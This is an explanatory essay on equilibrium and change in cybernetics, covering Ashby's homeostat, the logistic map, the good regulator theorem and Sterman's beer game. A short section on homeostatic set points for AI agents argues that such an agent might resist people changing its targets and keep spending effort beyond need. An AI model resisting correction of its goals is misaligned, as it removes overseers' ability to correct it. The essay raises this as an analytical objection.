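# Equilibrium and continual change in the control of complex adaptive systems

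## What it means for a system to settle

Cybernetics, the general study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies, took shape in the 1940s. Critics often complain that cybernetics and the later, related field of system dynamics (the computer modelling of feedback loops with delays) assume that a well-regulated system returns to an equilibrium. Research on complex adaptive systems, such as ecosystems, markets and groups of learning programs, describes systems that keep changing for as long as anyone observes them. These two accounts seem to conflict, but whether they do depends on what "settle" means, and the word covers several conditions of very different strength.

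A system's state is the set of values, at one moment, of all the quantities needed to work out what it does next. For a rolling billiard ball, these include position and momentum but not colour. Feedback is the effect of a system's output on its own later input. For example, a thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a chosen temperature, and the heat raises later readings until the thermostat switches the heating off. This is negative feedback because it reduces a deviation. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, as when people with colds infect others, who then infect more people.

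Negative feedback does not guarantee that a system will settle. *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001) points out that a delay between cause and effect can make a system swing around its equilibrium instead of returning to it, as when rabbits multiply only some weeks after the grass has grown back. The target may also move, as it does for a heat-seeking missile following an aircraft. The better the missile corrects its deviations from the aircraft's position, the more it has to turn.

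The biological model for much of this was homeostasis, a word the American physiologist Walter Cannon coined in 1926 for the steadiness of conditions inside the body. Cannon used it fairly loosely, and in 1932 described "a condition which may vary, but which is relatively constant" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Homeostasis Quotes*). Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, discuss his example of blood sugar, which normally varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. The body stores sugar at the top of this range and releases it at the bottom, and no single value is the target. They blame the cyberneticists for the narrower textbook version, in which negative feedback holds a quantity at one setpoint. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named cybernetics in a 1948 book, had argued with two colleagues in 1943 that all purposeful behaviour could be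 considered to require negative feedback, and physiologists adopted the thermostat as their model. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, find the same narrowing in medicine, where health becomes a stable condition to which the patient should return. The biologist C. H. Waddington later coined "homeorhesis" for a disturbed system's return to a path, such as the normal course of an embryo's growth, rather than to a state.

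### Equilibrium, cycle, bounded set

The complaint fits the textbooks that Bechtel and Bich quote better than it fits cybernetics as a whole. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956), a British psychiatrist who had already built a machine that searched for equilibrium, treats stability as a family of notions that share the idea that something about the system stays true while the system changes. If a cube is tilted by 5 degrees and released, its tilt changes from moment to moment, but it stays true that the tilt does not exceed 6 degrees. If a cone standing on its point is tilted by the same 5 degrees, that statement soon becomes false.

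A system settles most completely when its state stops changing. Ashby writes a system's rule as a transformation T, which turns each state into the next. An equilibrium, or fixed point, is a state x for which T(x) = x, so the system stays there unless something disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if, after a small displacement, applying T repeatedly brings the system back to x. A cube resting on a face is stable in this sense and a cone balanced on its point is not, while a billiard ball on a level table stays wherever a push leaves it. A claim of stability should specify the size of the displacement, since a pencil standing on its flat end may recover from a tilt of 1 degree but fall at 5. Stability is also not always desirable. Burning petrol, for example, is stable, which makes the fire hard to put out.

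A cycle is a weaker form of settling than an equilibrium, because the system keeps changing but repeatedly visits the same states in the same order. In one of Ashby's examples, with eight states named a to h, a system that starts at a passes through c, b, h and g, then returns to c and repeats. Anyone who knows the rule can work out that it will be at g after a thousand steps. Every system with a fixed rule and a finite number of states must end in an equilibrium or a cycle, because it eventually revisits a state and repeats itself from there. For a large system this guarantee has little practical use, because the cycle may take longer to complete than anyone will watch.

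A system settles in a still weaker sense when it enters a region of states and never leaves. Ashby calls this a stable region, but "bounded set" is less misleading because the system may move in any way inside it. An attractor is the state or set of states towards which a system moves from nearby starting points. It may be an equilibrium or a cycle, and the bounded set around it may be much larger.

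Ashby calls words like "equilibrium" and "stability" shorthand, and wants the user to be ready to replace them with the facts about states and trajectories. His notion of settling is much wider than a single resting state and includes orderly motion that never stops. It does assume a fixed transformation T and a fixed list of possible states, and those assumptions are a better target for critics of equilibrium thinking.

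### One rule at three settings

A single line of arithmetic produces all of this behaviour and one kind more. May (1976), in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics*, reviewed what mathematicians and ecologists knew about the "logistic" rule

next x = r × x × (1 − x),

a crude model of an insect population that breeds once a season. Here x is the size of the population on a scale from 0 to 1, the number r (between 1 and 4) sets how fast a small population grows, and the factor 1 − x stands for crowding. The table follows the rule for eight steps from a start of 0.2 and, at the highest setting of r, from 0.201 as well.

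| r | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 | 0.200 | 0.448 | 0.692 | 0.596 | 0.674 | 0.615 | 0.663 | 0.626 | 0.656 |
| 3.2 | 0.200 | 0.512 | 0.800 | 0.513 | 0.799 | 0.513 | 0.799 | 0.513 | 0.799 |
| 3.9 | 0.200 | 0.624 | 0.915 | 0.303 | 0.824 | 0.566 | 0.958 | 0.156 | 0.514 |
| 3.9 | 0.201 | 0.626 | 0.913 | 0.311 | 0.835 | 0.537 | 0.970 | 0.115 | 0.397 |

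At r = 2.8 the population approaches an equilibrium of about 0.643. At this equilibrium the next x equals the current x, which gives x = 1 − 1/r. The equilibrium is stable because each step multiplies a small deviation by about 2 − r, here −0.8, so the population lands on the other side of the equilibrium each time, about a fifth closer than before.

At r = 3.2 the multiplier is −1.2. The equilibrium still exists, at 0.6875, but each correction overshoots and leaves the population farther from equilibrium, until it alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799. The time average (the mean over a long run) is then about 0.656, so the equilibrium does not reliably predict even the average.

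The case also shows that the direction of a feedback does not by itself determine whether a system settles. Heylighen and Joslyn classify feedback by the sign of this multiplier and write that a negative one brings the system back, but this is true only when the multiplier is between −1 and 0. Ashby warns of the converse mistake, which is to assume that positive feedback must cause runaway growth. In his example, two quantities each become half of the other at every step. A rise in one produces a rise in the other, but both shrink toward zero.

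As r increases, the two-step cycle becomes a four-step cycle at about 3.449, then cycles of eight, sixteen and more steps. Chaos begins at about 3.570, according to *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*. Chaos is motion under a fixed rule that never repeats and in which tiny initial differences grow large. In the table, the two populations at r = 3.9 stay close for about four steps, but by the eleventh they are 0.345 and 0.717. Because population measurements always contain some error, even someone who knows the rule exactly cannot predict the state far ahead.

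The population's limits are easy to predict. The product x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, so no step can end above 3.9/4, or 0.975. The lowest value comes right after the highest and is 3.9 × 0.975 × 0.025, or about 0.095. After the first few steps, the population always stays between these two values.

For r = 4, May gives the exact density with which a long run of values spreads over the range from 0 to 1, which is proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)). The curve is symmetrical, so the population averages 0.5 over time, although it spends less time near 0.5 than near either end. The formula also implies that the population falls below 0.1 on about one step in five. The timing of these crashes can't be predicted far ahead, but their long-run frequency is as well determined as the average.

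The chaotic range contains narrow windows of r in which a short cycle takes over, such as a three-step cycle between about 3.828 and 3.842. None of the windows that May tabulates, for basic cycles of up to six steps, contains 3.9, though a very long cycle would look much like chaos to an observer. May thought this fine structure irrelevant for most practical purposes and called for a probabilistic description. That seems right, because a small error in r can change the kind of attractor altogether but barely moves the upper limit of r/4.

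May reports that when a similar rule was fitted to 24 field populations and 4 laboratory ones, the field populations tended towards a stable equilibrium and the laboratory ones towards oscillation or chaos. He advises caution with the result, partly because no species in nature lives in isolation from others.

### When the system alters its own rule

So far r has been fixed. *Adaptation to the Edge of Chaos in the Self-Adjusting Logistic Map* instead lets r change slowly, by amounts that depend only on x. r ends up at the boundary between the orderly and the chaotic settings, the "edge of chaos". Some researchers believe that this happens in any system whose feedback filters out rapid changes and passes on slow ones, according to *Dynamics of Oscillators Coupled by a Medium with Adaptive Impact* (2012). The likely reason is that the ups and downs of a short cycle cancel within a few steps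 and leave r unchanged, whereas chaotic ones do not cancel, so r keeps changing until it reaches an orderly setting. Feedback can also be designed to suppress chaos. *Chaos suppression via adaptive feedback control of intermittency* (2026) does this for a family of exactly solvable maps by giving their control parameter a rule of its own and coupling it to the state.

Ashby's scheme still covers all of this, because x and r together form a state that follows a fixed rule and has attractors. But in open-ended change, the rules or the possible states themselves change, and no larger rule that anyone could write down covers those changes, so there need not be a fixed attractor. For example, a new species that reaches a lake adds a quantity that the old description of the lake did not contain. Heylighen and Joslyn note that traditional mathematical models assume a closed set of states. Even if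 some fixed rule underlies the changes, perhaps in the physics, it doesn't help someone who has to make a forecast.

### What can still be predicted

We can judge whether a system has settled by asking what someone could have predicted about it. Several things might be predictable, and each requires different evidence.

- The state at a given later time. This takes the rule and the present state, and under chaos it takes more precision than anyone has.
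- The limits within which the state stays. Observation can refute a limit but cannot establish one. The figure of 0.975 came from the rule, without any observation at all.
- The time average. When a system is unpredictable from step to step, Ashby suggests cutting a long record into sections and checking whether the averages, at least, are predictable from one section to the next.
- The frequency of some event, such as a population crash. The method is the same, but a rare event needs a far longer record.

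Some systems may not settle in any of these senses. Past averages and frequencies will hold in the future only if the process that produced them stays the same, and under open-ended change there is no guarantee that it will.

The hard cases are complex adaptive systems, which consist of many interacting parts that change their own rules of behaviour in response to results, like traders who drop a losing strategy. John Holland, a founder of the field, held that such systems never settle. Heylighen and Joslyn, who regard the field as the successor to cybernetics, complain that it has largely ignored goals and control.

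Once many of the parts learn, nobody can observe the whole system, because its state now includes the current rule of every part. A hundred parts with ten possible rules each have 10 to the power of 100 joint states. A rule is also harder to observe than a temperature, because it shows only in what the part does in the situations that happen to arise, and the part may have changed it by the next observation. Testing the parts one at a time does not solve this problem because, as Ashby observed, altering one factor in systems such as brains and economies immediately alters others.

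An overseer therefore observes only some of the parts, some of the time. If the unwatched parts resemble the watched ones, this sample is enough to estimate an average or the frequency of a common event. It is not enough to establish that no part ever goes outside its limits. That requires showing from the system's own rule that it cannot leave them, as was possible for the logistic rule at r = 3.9.

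## Ashby's homeostat: a machine that searches for equilibrium

Ashby wanted to know how a brain, if it is only a machine, could learn behaviour that no inborn reflex fixes. A kitten, for example, may at first spit at a fire, dab at it with a paw or walk almost into it, but later it sits just close enough to keep warm. Ashby's answer was the homeostat, a machine he completed in March 1948 and described at length in *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952).

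The homeostat has four identical units. Each has a pivoted magnet with a needle that can swing to either side of a central position. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end and picks up a voltage that depends on the wire's position. The unit turns this voltage into a current proportional to the needle's deviation from the centre. The current flows through coils that push on the magnets of the other three units, and it also feeds back to the unit itself.

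On its way to a coil, a current from another unit passes through two adjustable components. One sets its direction and the other sets how much of it gets through. If x₁ to x₄ are the deviations of the four needles, then over longer timescales the first unit roughly follows the rule

rate of change of x₁ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄,

and the others follow rules of the same form. The number a₁₂, for example, gives the strength with which unit 2 pushes unit 1, and its sign gives the direction. These numbers make up the machine's wiring.

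### Two loops

The fast loop connects the four needles. When someone pushes one needle aside, it moves the other three. If the wiring is suitable, their currents push it back and all four return to the centre. Otherwise, the needles drive each other outwards at increasing speed.

The slow loop changes the wiring. Each unit has a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position gives the incoming currents different directions and strengths, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. Four such switches provide 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a unit's needle swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes, and the unit's switch advances one position every two or three seconds until the needle comes back. The machine therefore keeps any wiring that holds the needles inside their limits and abandons any that doesn't. It doesn't calculate which wiring would be better,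 and it abandons wiring that nearly works just as it abandons wiring that fails badly.

Ashby called a system with both loops ultrastable, and compared it with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it turns a slight roll into a steeper one and persists to the end. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but once the plane had tilted far enough, the switches would start to move, and they would go on moving until some setting levelled the plane. (The plane would have to survive the search.)

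If the homeostat's state is taken to include the four switch positions as well as the four needle positions, a fixed rule determines what happens next. To an observer who watched only the needles, the machine would seem to change its own rule from time to time. These changes are not open-ended, because Ashby had built every wiring the machine could use into the switches beforehand.

### The glass fibre

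After finishing the machine, Ashby tested it on complications he had not thought of while building it. In one test he ran three units together and pushed one needle aside to confirm that it returned to the centre. He then joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. This made the machine unstable. The needles ran out to their limits, and the switches stepped until they reached a setting that made the machine stable with the fibre in place, which Ashby confirmed with another push. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again.

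The last step shows that the equilibrium depended on both the machine and its surroundings, since the new wiring worked only with the fibre attached. The length of a search depends largely on luck. In a simpler test, with a single unit connected to itself, Ashby reversed the connection twice. The next switch position restored stability the first time, but it took four positions the second time.

The homeostat searches for wiring that keeps its needles within bounds, whether or not they reach equilibrium. Its relay responds only when a needle goes too far, so the search ends as soon as the needles stay within those bounds. Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, notes that they may then come to rest or oscillate steadily. He built a small robot on Ashby's plan, with two units driving its two motors, and had it pick new random wiring whenever the light from a lamp fell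 below a set level. He counted a wiring as stable if it lasted a minute. One such wiring sent the robot around the lamp in reverse, about once every 6.7 seconds. The wiring stayed fixed while the robot kept moving in an easily predictable cycle. Because the wiring was picked at random, nobody could have predicted which one the search would stop at.

### Does everything go to equilibrium?

In the 1960 second edition of his book, Ashby made a much broader claim about all isolated systems whose present state determines the next one. He wrote that "from whatever state they have initially, they go towards states of equilibrium". On this view, adaptation needs no special explanation, because any such system will lose what is unstable and keep what lasts.

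Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who admires the book, quotes the passage in his notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* and calls parts of it overstated. He gives chaotic Hamiltonian systems, which are roughly mechanical systems without friction, as a counterexample. Some of them pass through nearly all the states available to them and never reach equilibrium. Shalizi would like to redo the essential parts of the book in modern terms, with "attractor" in place of "equilibrium", and work out where Ashby's results fail.

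The new word covers cases like the logistic rule at r = 3.9, which has an equilibrium but moves away from it, but not Shalizi's own counterexample. In a frictionless system, a block of neighbouring starting states keeps its volume as it moves, so it can't shrink onto a smaller set, and there is no attractor. The claim must therefore also be restricted to systems that lose energy and stay within bounds. The homeostat qualifies because its magnets lose energy dragging wires through water, and stops limit how far its needles can move.

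Even with this repair, the claim supports less than Ashby wanted, because a system can settle into a bad attractor. The homeostat ends in acceptable states because Ashby chose the limits, and the relays reject any state outside them.

### The problem of size

Searching by blind trial works when there are few units. Suppose each of N units has a one-half chance of picking a right setting, and all must be right in the same trial. The chance of success is then (1/2)^N, so the search takes 2^N trials on average. If each unit can instead keep a right setting while the others continue searching, the search takes only as long as the slowest unit.

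| Units | Average trials, all right at once | Average trials, each keeps a right setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5.7 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 8.0 |

Ashby did a similar calculation in his chapter on fully connected systems. He assumed that each wiring has a one in ten chance of suiting any one environment, and that finding a wiring for a single environment takes a second. Finding one that suits three environments then takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. He thought that a homeostat of a hundred units would have practically no chance of succeeding. He also generated arrays of random whole numbers between −9 and 9, treated each as the wiring of a machine and tested it for stability. He admitted that the results proved little, but they suggested that large systems put together at random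 are rarely stable.

Ashby's solution was to drop the assumption that every part affects every other part all the time. The coughing reflex follows the same pattern whether a person stands or sits, and a learner can acquire a new reflex without upsetting an old one. He concluded that an adaptive system must contain many variables that are active only some of the time, so that one part of the system can adapt while others stay as they are. This is roughly the right-hand column of the table.

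Whether a real system can use that column depends on whether a part's setting can be right by itself. Often it can't. No movement of the tongue is right or wrong in itself, to take an example from Ashby's first chapter, because it depends on what the teeth are doing. His appendix contains a more alarming case, with three quantities that follow the rules

rate of change of x = −3x − 2y + 2z

rate of change of y = −6x − 5y + 6z

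rate of change of z = −5x + 2y − 4z.

If any two of the three variables are held at zero, the third returns to zero after a push. If any one is held at zero, the other two also return. But when all three are free, the system is unstable, and a small deviation eventually grows by about a third in each unit of time. Testing each variable alone and then each pair would not reveal this instability.

In a simulated robot described in *Ashby's mobile homeostat* (Battle, 2014), adding units lengthened the time to reach equilibrium, and reducing the connections between them shortened it. This agrees with the arithmetic in direction, but direction alone doesn't show whether the time doubles with every added unit or grows more slowly. Two unconnected units could still control the robot, because each responded to the movements the other caused.

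### Requisite variety

A better search can't help if no available response is good enough. Ashby's 1956 law of requisite variety concerns this limit. In the table, the weather raises the temperature of a room by 0 to 5 degrees, and a cooler can lower it by 0, 1 or 2. Each entry shows how many degrees above normal the room ends up.

| Rise due to weather | Cooler off | Cooler low | Cooler high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
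| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

No column contains the same number twice, so each response can produce a given temperature in at most one kind of weather. With three responses, a given temperature can occur in at most three kinds of weather, so six kinds of weather produce at least two temperatures. The operator can reach this minimum by choosing off, low, high, off, low, high, which leaves the room at 0 for the first three kinds of weather and at 3 for the rest. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes, as long as each response gives a different outcome for every disturbance.

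An overseer with fewer responses than the system has disturbances therefore can't hold the system to a single outcome, however skilful the overseer is. Being unable to tell disturbances apart has the same effect as lacking responses. If the operator can't distinguish a rise of 1 from a rise of 2, he or she responds to both in the same way, and the room ends at two different temperatures.

The law applies only where the condition on the columns holds, though. An off switch violates that condition by producing the same outcome for every disturbance. This makes the switch valuable to an overseer with few options, but the outcome is that the system does no work. The overseer can also accept a wider target. If any temperature from 0 to 3 is acceptable, three settings are enough for all six kinds of weather, and the cooler can stay off for the first four.

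### Must a regulator contain a model?

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later made a stronger claim, which they used as the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). They consider a regulator that gives a response r to each event s in a system, where s and r together determine the outcome z. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out more evenly. An optimal regulator minimizes H.

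The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Using the response with the more common outcome slightly more often in place of the other would make the outcomes less evenly distributed and so lower H, but H was already minimal. All the responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the regulator can drop all but one of them without raising H. It then follows a fixed rule that assigns one response to each event, and the theorem uses "model" to mean only this rule.

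The cooler's operator has such a rule: off, low, high, off, low, high. Anyone could follow it without knowing about weather or heat. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, and call them "unnecessarily complex". They still conclude that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment, but this requires a much richer notion of model than the one their proof covers. People still overread the theorem. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* presents it as a stronger version of requisite variety, and *good regulator theorem* (2021), a note on its relevance to machine learning, reports that people usually take it as a strong argument for AI systems with explicit models of their surroundings.

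John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks the original paper's title may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. The proof assumes that the regulator has direct access to the system's state, so a device that just copied the state to its output would count as a model. He gives conditions under which an optimal regulator does need something closer to a model in the usual sense. The regulator receives some data, has to store a summary of them, and only later receives one of many possible tasks. If it stores no more than it needs and the tasks are varied enough, the summary must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the data. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original result to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

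Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, start from a definition of regulation that fits the homeostat well. An observer names a set of good joint states of regulator and environment, and the regulator counts as good if at least one group of these states is closed, meaning that once in the group, the system stays there. For each state of the regulator, the observer can list the environment states that accompany it in the closed group and treat that list as the regulator's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new input, much as a careful reasoner's would. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having a model, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state and one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues reject the advice that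 designers must begin by building a model, and the homeostat is evidence for their position, since its switches reach a working setting without one.

### Set points for AI agents

The homeostat has a present-day descendant in a proposal about what AI agents should aim for. Discussions of AI risk often imagine an agent that maximises some quantity without limit, such as the number of paperclips in the world. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* proposes to give agents several quantities to keep near set points instead. In its simplest form, the agent's score is

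−w₁(x₁ − t₁)² − w₂(x₂ − t₂)² − …,

where each x is a quantity, t is its target and w is a weight. Too much then costs as much as too little. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips has no reason to make more, and because of the squares it gains most by attending to whatever is furthest off target. Once everything is near its set point the agent can rest, and according to the proposal it should also have little reason to resist new instructions.

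This removes the incentive to push one quantity to an extreme, but it doesn't limit effort. Suppose the agent has made 100 paperclips but assigns a 1 per cent chance to having miscounted by one. A recount improves its expected score slightly, and so does the next, and the gain never quite reaches zero. The proposal discusses this problem for safety checks and relies on diminishing returns to end them. But the agent stops only if another term in the score subtracts more for the time and materials than a recount adds. Safety then depends on the designer having included that term and given it the right weight.

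It is also doubtful that the agent would be as open to correction as expected. If an agent scores the future by today's targets, a person who is about to change those targets could lower its score. Under the proposal, the agent would assume from the start that its targets may change, but the details still need to be worked out and tested.

Ashby's machine had weaknesses that carry over to later systems. It worked well only if its limits were well placed. Ashby compared this to how animals spit out bitter strychnine but have no defence against a tasteless poison. The machine also could not cope with sudden harm that was not preceded by a change in the quantities it regulated. Another weakness is that set points do not specify how the agent should meet them. Many of the stable solutions that Battle's robot found were just spinning on the spot, which keeps the light level constant but achieves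 nothing else.

The proposal lists interference between several such agents as an open problem, and suggests some hierarchy of authority among them. As with Ashby's three quantities, three agents might each hold their set points when run alone or in any pair, but drive each other away from them when all three run at once.

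## The beer distribution game: system dynamics and delayed correction

The homeostat's needles pushed one another within moments, so its corrections were never far out of date. In a business, a correction can take weeks to arrive. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed system dynamics from the late 1950s to study the effects of such delays.

A system dynamics model consists of stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays. A stock is something that accumulates, such as the beer in a warehouse, and a flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains. A stock's level is its starting level plus everything that has flowed in, minus everything that has flowed out. Feedback loops run from stocks back to flows, as when a manager checks the warehouse before placing an order. Delays also involve stocks, because beer that a manager has ordered but not yet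 received accumulates in a supply line. The state of the model consists of all its stock levels, including those in the supply lines.

The criticism that such models assume a return to equilibrium is usually part of a broader criticism of systems theory and cybernetics. In *A Complex Adaptive Systems Model of Organization Change*, Dooley (1997) writes that in these theories, outside fluctuations "force the system to adjust in order to maintain equilibrium", while negative feedback dampens their effect. On the complexity view, equilibrium is only one of several possible states. Dooley doesn't name system dynamics, but the criticism would also apply to it because it uses the same negative feedback loops.

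John Sterman, who continued Forrester's line of work at MIT, describes these loops differently. His *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987) presents a general model of a manager trying to keep a stock near a target, with examples ranging from a firm's inventory to the temperature of a morning shower. He writes that the "characteristic behavior modes of many of these systems include oscillation and instability".

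The charge conflates a modelling method, a claim about what people try to do, and a prediction that they will succeed. Modellers often start a simulation in equilibrium so that any later movement must result from the disturbance they introduce. Their models also contain goal-seeking loops, in which someone compares a stock with a target and tries to close the gap. Whether they succeed depends on the length of the delay and the strength of the correction.

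### A delay worked by hand

Let the gap be the target minus the stock, and suppose that routine orders already replace whatever customers take. At each step, a manager also orders k times the current gap, but the order arrives one step late. The gap then follows the rule

next gap = gap − k × previous gap.

The table starts each case with two gaps of 1.

| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
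| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 3.63 | 1.00 | −4.44 | −5.94 |

At k = 1, the manager sees a gap of 1 and orders 1. At the next step the gap is still 1, because the order has not arrived, so the manager orders 1 again. The first order closes the gap and the second produces a surplus. The manager then makes the same mistake in the other direction, and the sequence repeats every six steps indefinitely. A gap of 1 is sometimes followed by a gap of 1 and sometimes by a gap of 0, so the system's state must include both the gap and the order on its way.

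To find the general pattern, we can look for gaps that change by a constant factor λ at each step. The rule then requires λ² = λ − k. When k is above 1/4, this equation has no real solution and the gap moves in waves. Their size changes by a factor of √k per step, so they die away if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. At exactly 1 they keep their starting size, so this cycle is not an attractor. Starting from 2, 2 would give a cycle twice as large.

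The feedback is negative in every row, since a shortage raises orders and a surplus lowers them. Without a delay, the next gap would be (1 − k) × gap, so k = 1 would close the gap in a single step and even k = 1.5 would close it eventually. Delay lowers the limit on k below which the equilibrium is stable, from 2 without a delay to 1 with a delay of one step and about 0.62 with a delay of two.

The manager can also fix the problem without lowering k. Suppose the manager subtracts whatever is already on order from the gap, then orders k times the remainder. With k = 1, the gaps are now 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and stay at zero. Because the manager is responding to the gap that will remain once the pending order arrives, the delay no longer lowers the limit on k, which returns to 2.

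### Four players and one change in demand

Managers and students have played the beer distribution game, developed at MIT, since around 1960. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above, except the factory, which schedules its own production. Orders and shipments both take time to arrive. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50 and a case of unfilled orders costs $1. The players all try to keep the team's total cost low, but they may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

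Sterman analysed games that he had collected over four years. Each began in equilibrium, with 12 cases in every inventory and four cases a week moving through every stage. In week 5, customer demand rose to eight cases a week and stayed there until the game stopped at around week 36. He chose this single step because it "creates a disequilibrium disturbance to which the subjects must react", and because it made the results easier to analyse than a realistic demand pattern would. He kept 11 of the 48 games, with 44 players, because the records of the others contained too many errors. The discarded games tended to be slightly wilder, so the sample probably overstates how well people play.

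The table gives averages over the 11 games.

|  | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak orders, cases per week | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Largest backlog, cases | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Largest inventory, cases | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Cost | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Benchmark cost | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

A rise of four cases a week at the shop became a rise of 28 at the factory. The average team spent $2,028 against a benchmark of $204. Sterman set the benchmark by simulating one simple ordering rule with many different settings and taking the lowest cost. Another rule might do better, but he chose the settings by testing them on the same pattern of demand the players faced, which they couldn't know in advance. The tenfold difference is therefore only a rough measure of how badly they played.

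Inventories swung from shortage to surplus with an average period of 21 weeks, although customers bought a constant amount after week 5. Orders tended to peak later and higher the farther a player was from the customer. Inventories did not settle during the game, but the sequence was so similar from team to team that someone who had watched a few games could have predicted the outline of the next. The game lasted 36 weeks, which is too short to tell whether swings with a 21-week period would eventually have died away or continued indefinitely.

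### Orders that players forget

Sterman's explanation is that players ignore most of what they have already ordered. He compares this to a diner who orders a meal whenever a waiter passes, because he or she is still hungry, and stops only when the first plate arrives. To test the idea, he fitted a rule to each player's decisions:

order = expected demand + α × (target − inventory − β × supply line),

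with zero in place of any negative result. Here α is the fraction of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the fraction of the supply line that the player takes into account. A player with β = 1 counts every case on order, and one with β = 0 forgets an order until it arrives. In the simulations behind the benchmark, the best setting was α = 1 and β = 1, which agrees with the hand calculation.

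The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a value above two-thirds. On average, the rule accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in a player's orders. One factory manager had α = 0.65 and β = 0, with a supply line three weeks long. This manager ordered about two-thirds of the shortage three times before any of the new beer arrived. Orders reached 50 cases a week, and the inventory later rose to 69 cases. The hand calculation gives a limit of 0.62 for a three-week wait, so this manager's α was slightly too high for the factory to settle, even with constant demand. Another factory manager had α = 0.35 and a β of about 1. When the distributor's orders rose to 50 cases, this manager increased production by less than the orders had risen.

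Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand after the game, most drew a wave that peaked between 12 and 40 cases a week, and some refused to believe the true figures. A player who blames the customers will try to forecast demand better, but even a perfect forecast would not stop someone who ignores the supply line from ordering too much.

Sterman concedes that a real manager is unlikely to forget an order, but suggests that the problem arises in whole industries. Property developers know about their own half-finished offices but not about everyone else's, so as a group they can overbuild even if each keeps perfect records. In American industrial production from 1947 to 1987, the typical deviation from trend was 6.2 per cent for consumer goods, 6.3 per cent for intermediate goods and 10.0 per cent for materials. The increase towards raw materials fits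 the game, but nearly all of it comes at the last stage, and it could have other causes.

### Cycles and chaos from fitted rules

Researchers can run a fitted ordering rule for as long as they like, which they can't do with a player. Mosekilde, Larsen and Sterman simulated rules of this kind in the game. Depending on the settings, the chain returned to equilibrium, cycled, became chaotic or moved quasiperiodically. Quasiperiodic motion combines rhythms that never come back into step, so it does not repeat, but unlike in chaos, small differences do not grow.

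The arithmetic of the previous sections cannot produce chaos, because waves in a linear rule only grow, shrink or keep their size. In *Nonlinear dynamic phenomena in the beer model*, Mosekilde and Laugesen trace the model's complex behavior to the requirement that quantities such as orders can't be negative. In the hand calculation at k = 1.5, if customers take one unit at each step and the manager can't order less than zero, a surplus of any size shrinks by at most one unit per step. The gaps go 1, 1, −0.50, −2, −1.25, −0.25, 0.75, 1.13, 0, −1.69 and so on, and from this start they can never leave the range between −6 and 2. Close to equilibrium, the old rule still applies and pushes the gap away. The system therefore keeps moving within a bounded set, as the logistic rule does at r = 3.9.

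Mosekilde and colleagues found that, in some regions, every setting had others arbitrarily close to it that produced a different kind of motion. Sterman estimated α and β only to the nearest 0.05, and many of the estimates had a wide margin of error, so in those regions they could not establish whether a given team was heading for a cycle or for chaos. The claim that the results are "direct experimental evidence" of chaos produced by real people is therefore too strong. The experiment provided evidence about the players' rules, and the chaos appeared when a computer applied those rules for far longer than any game lasted.

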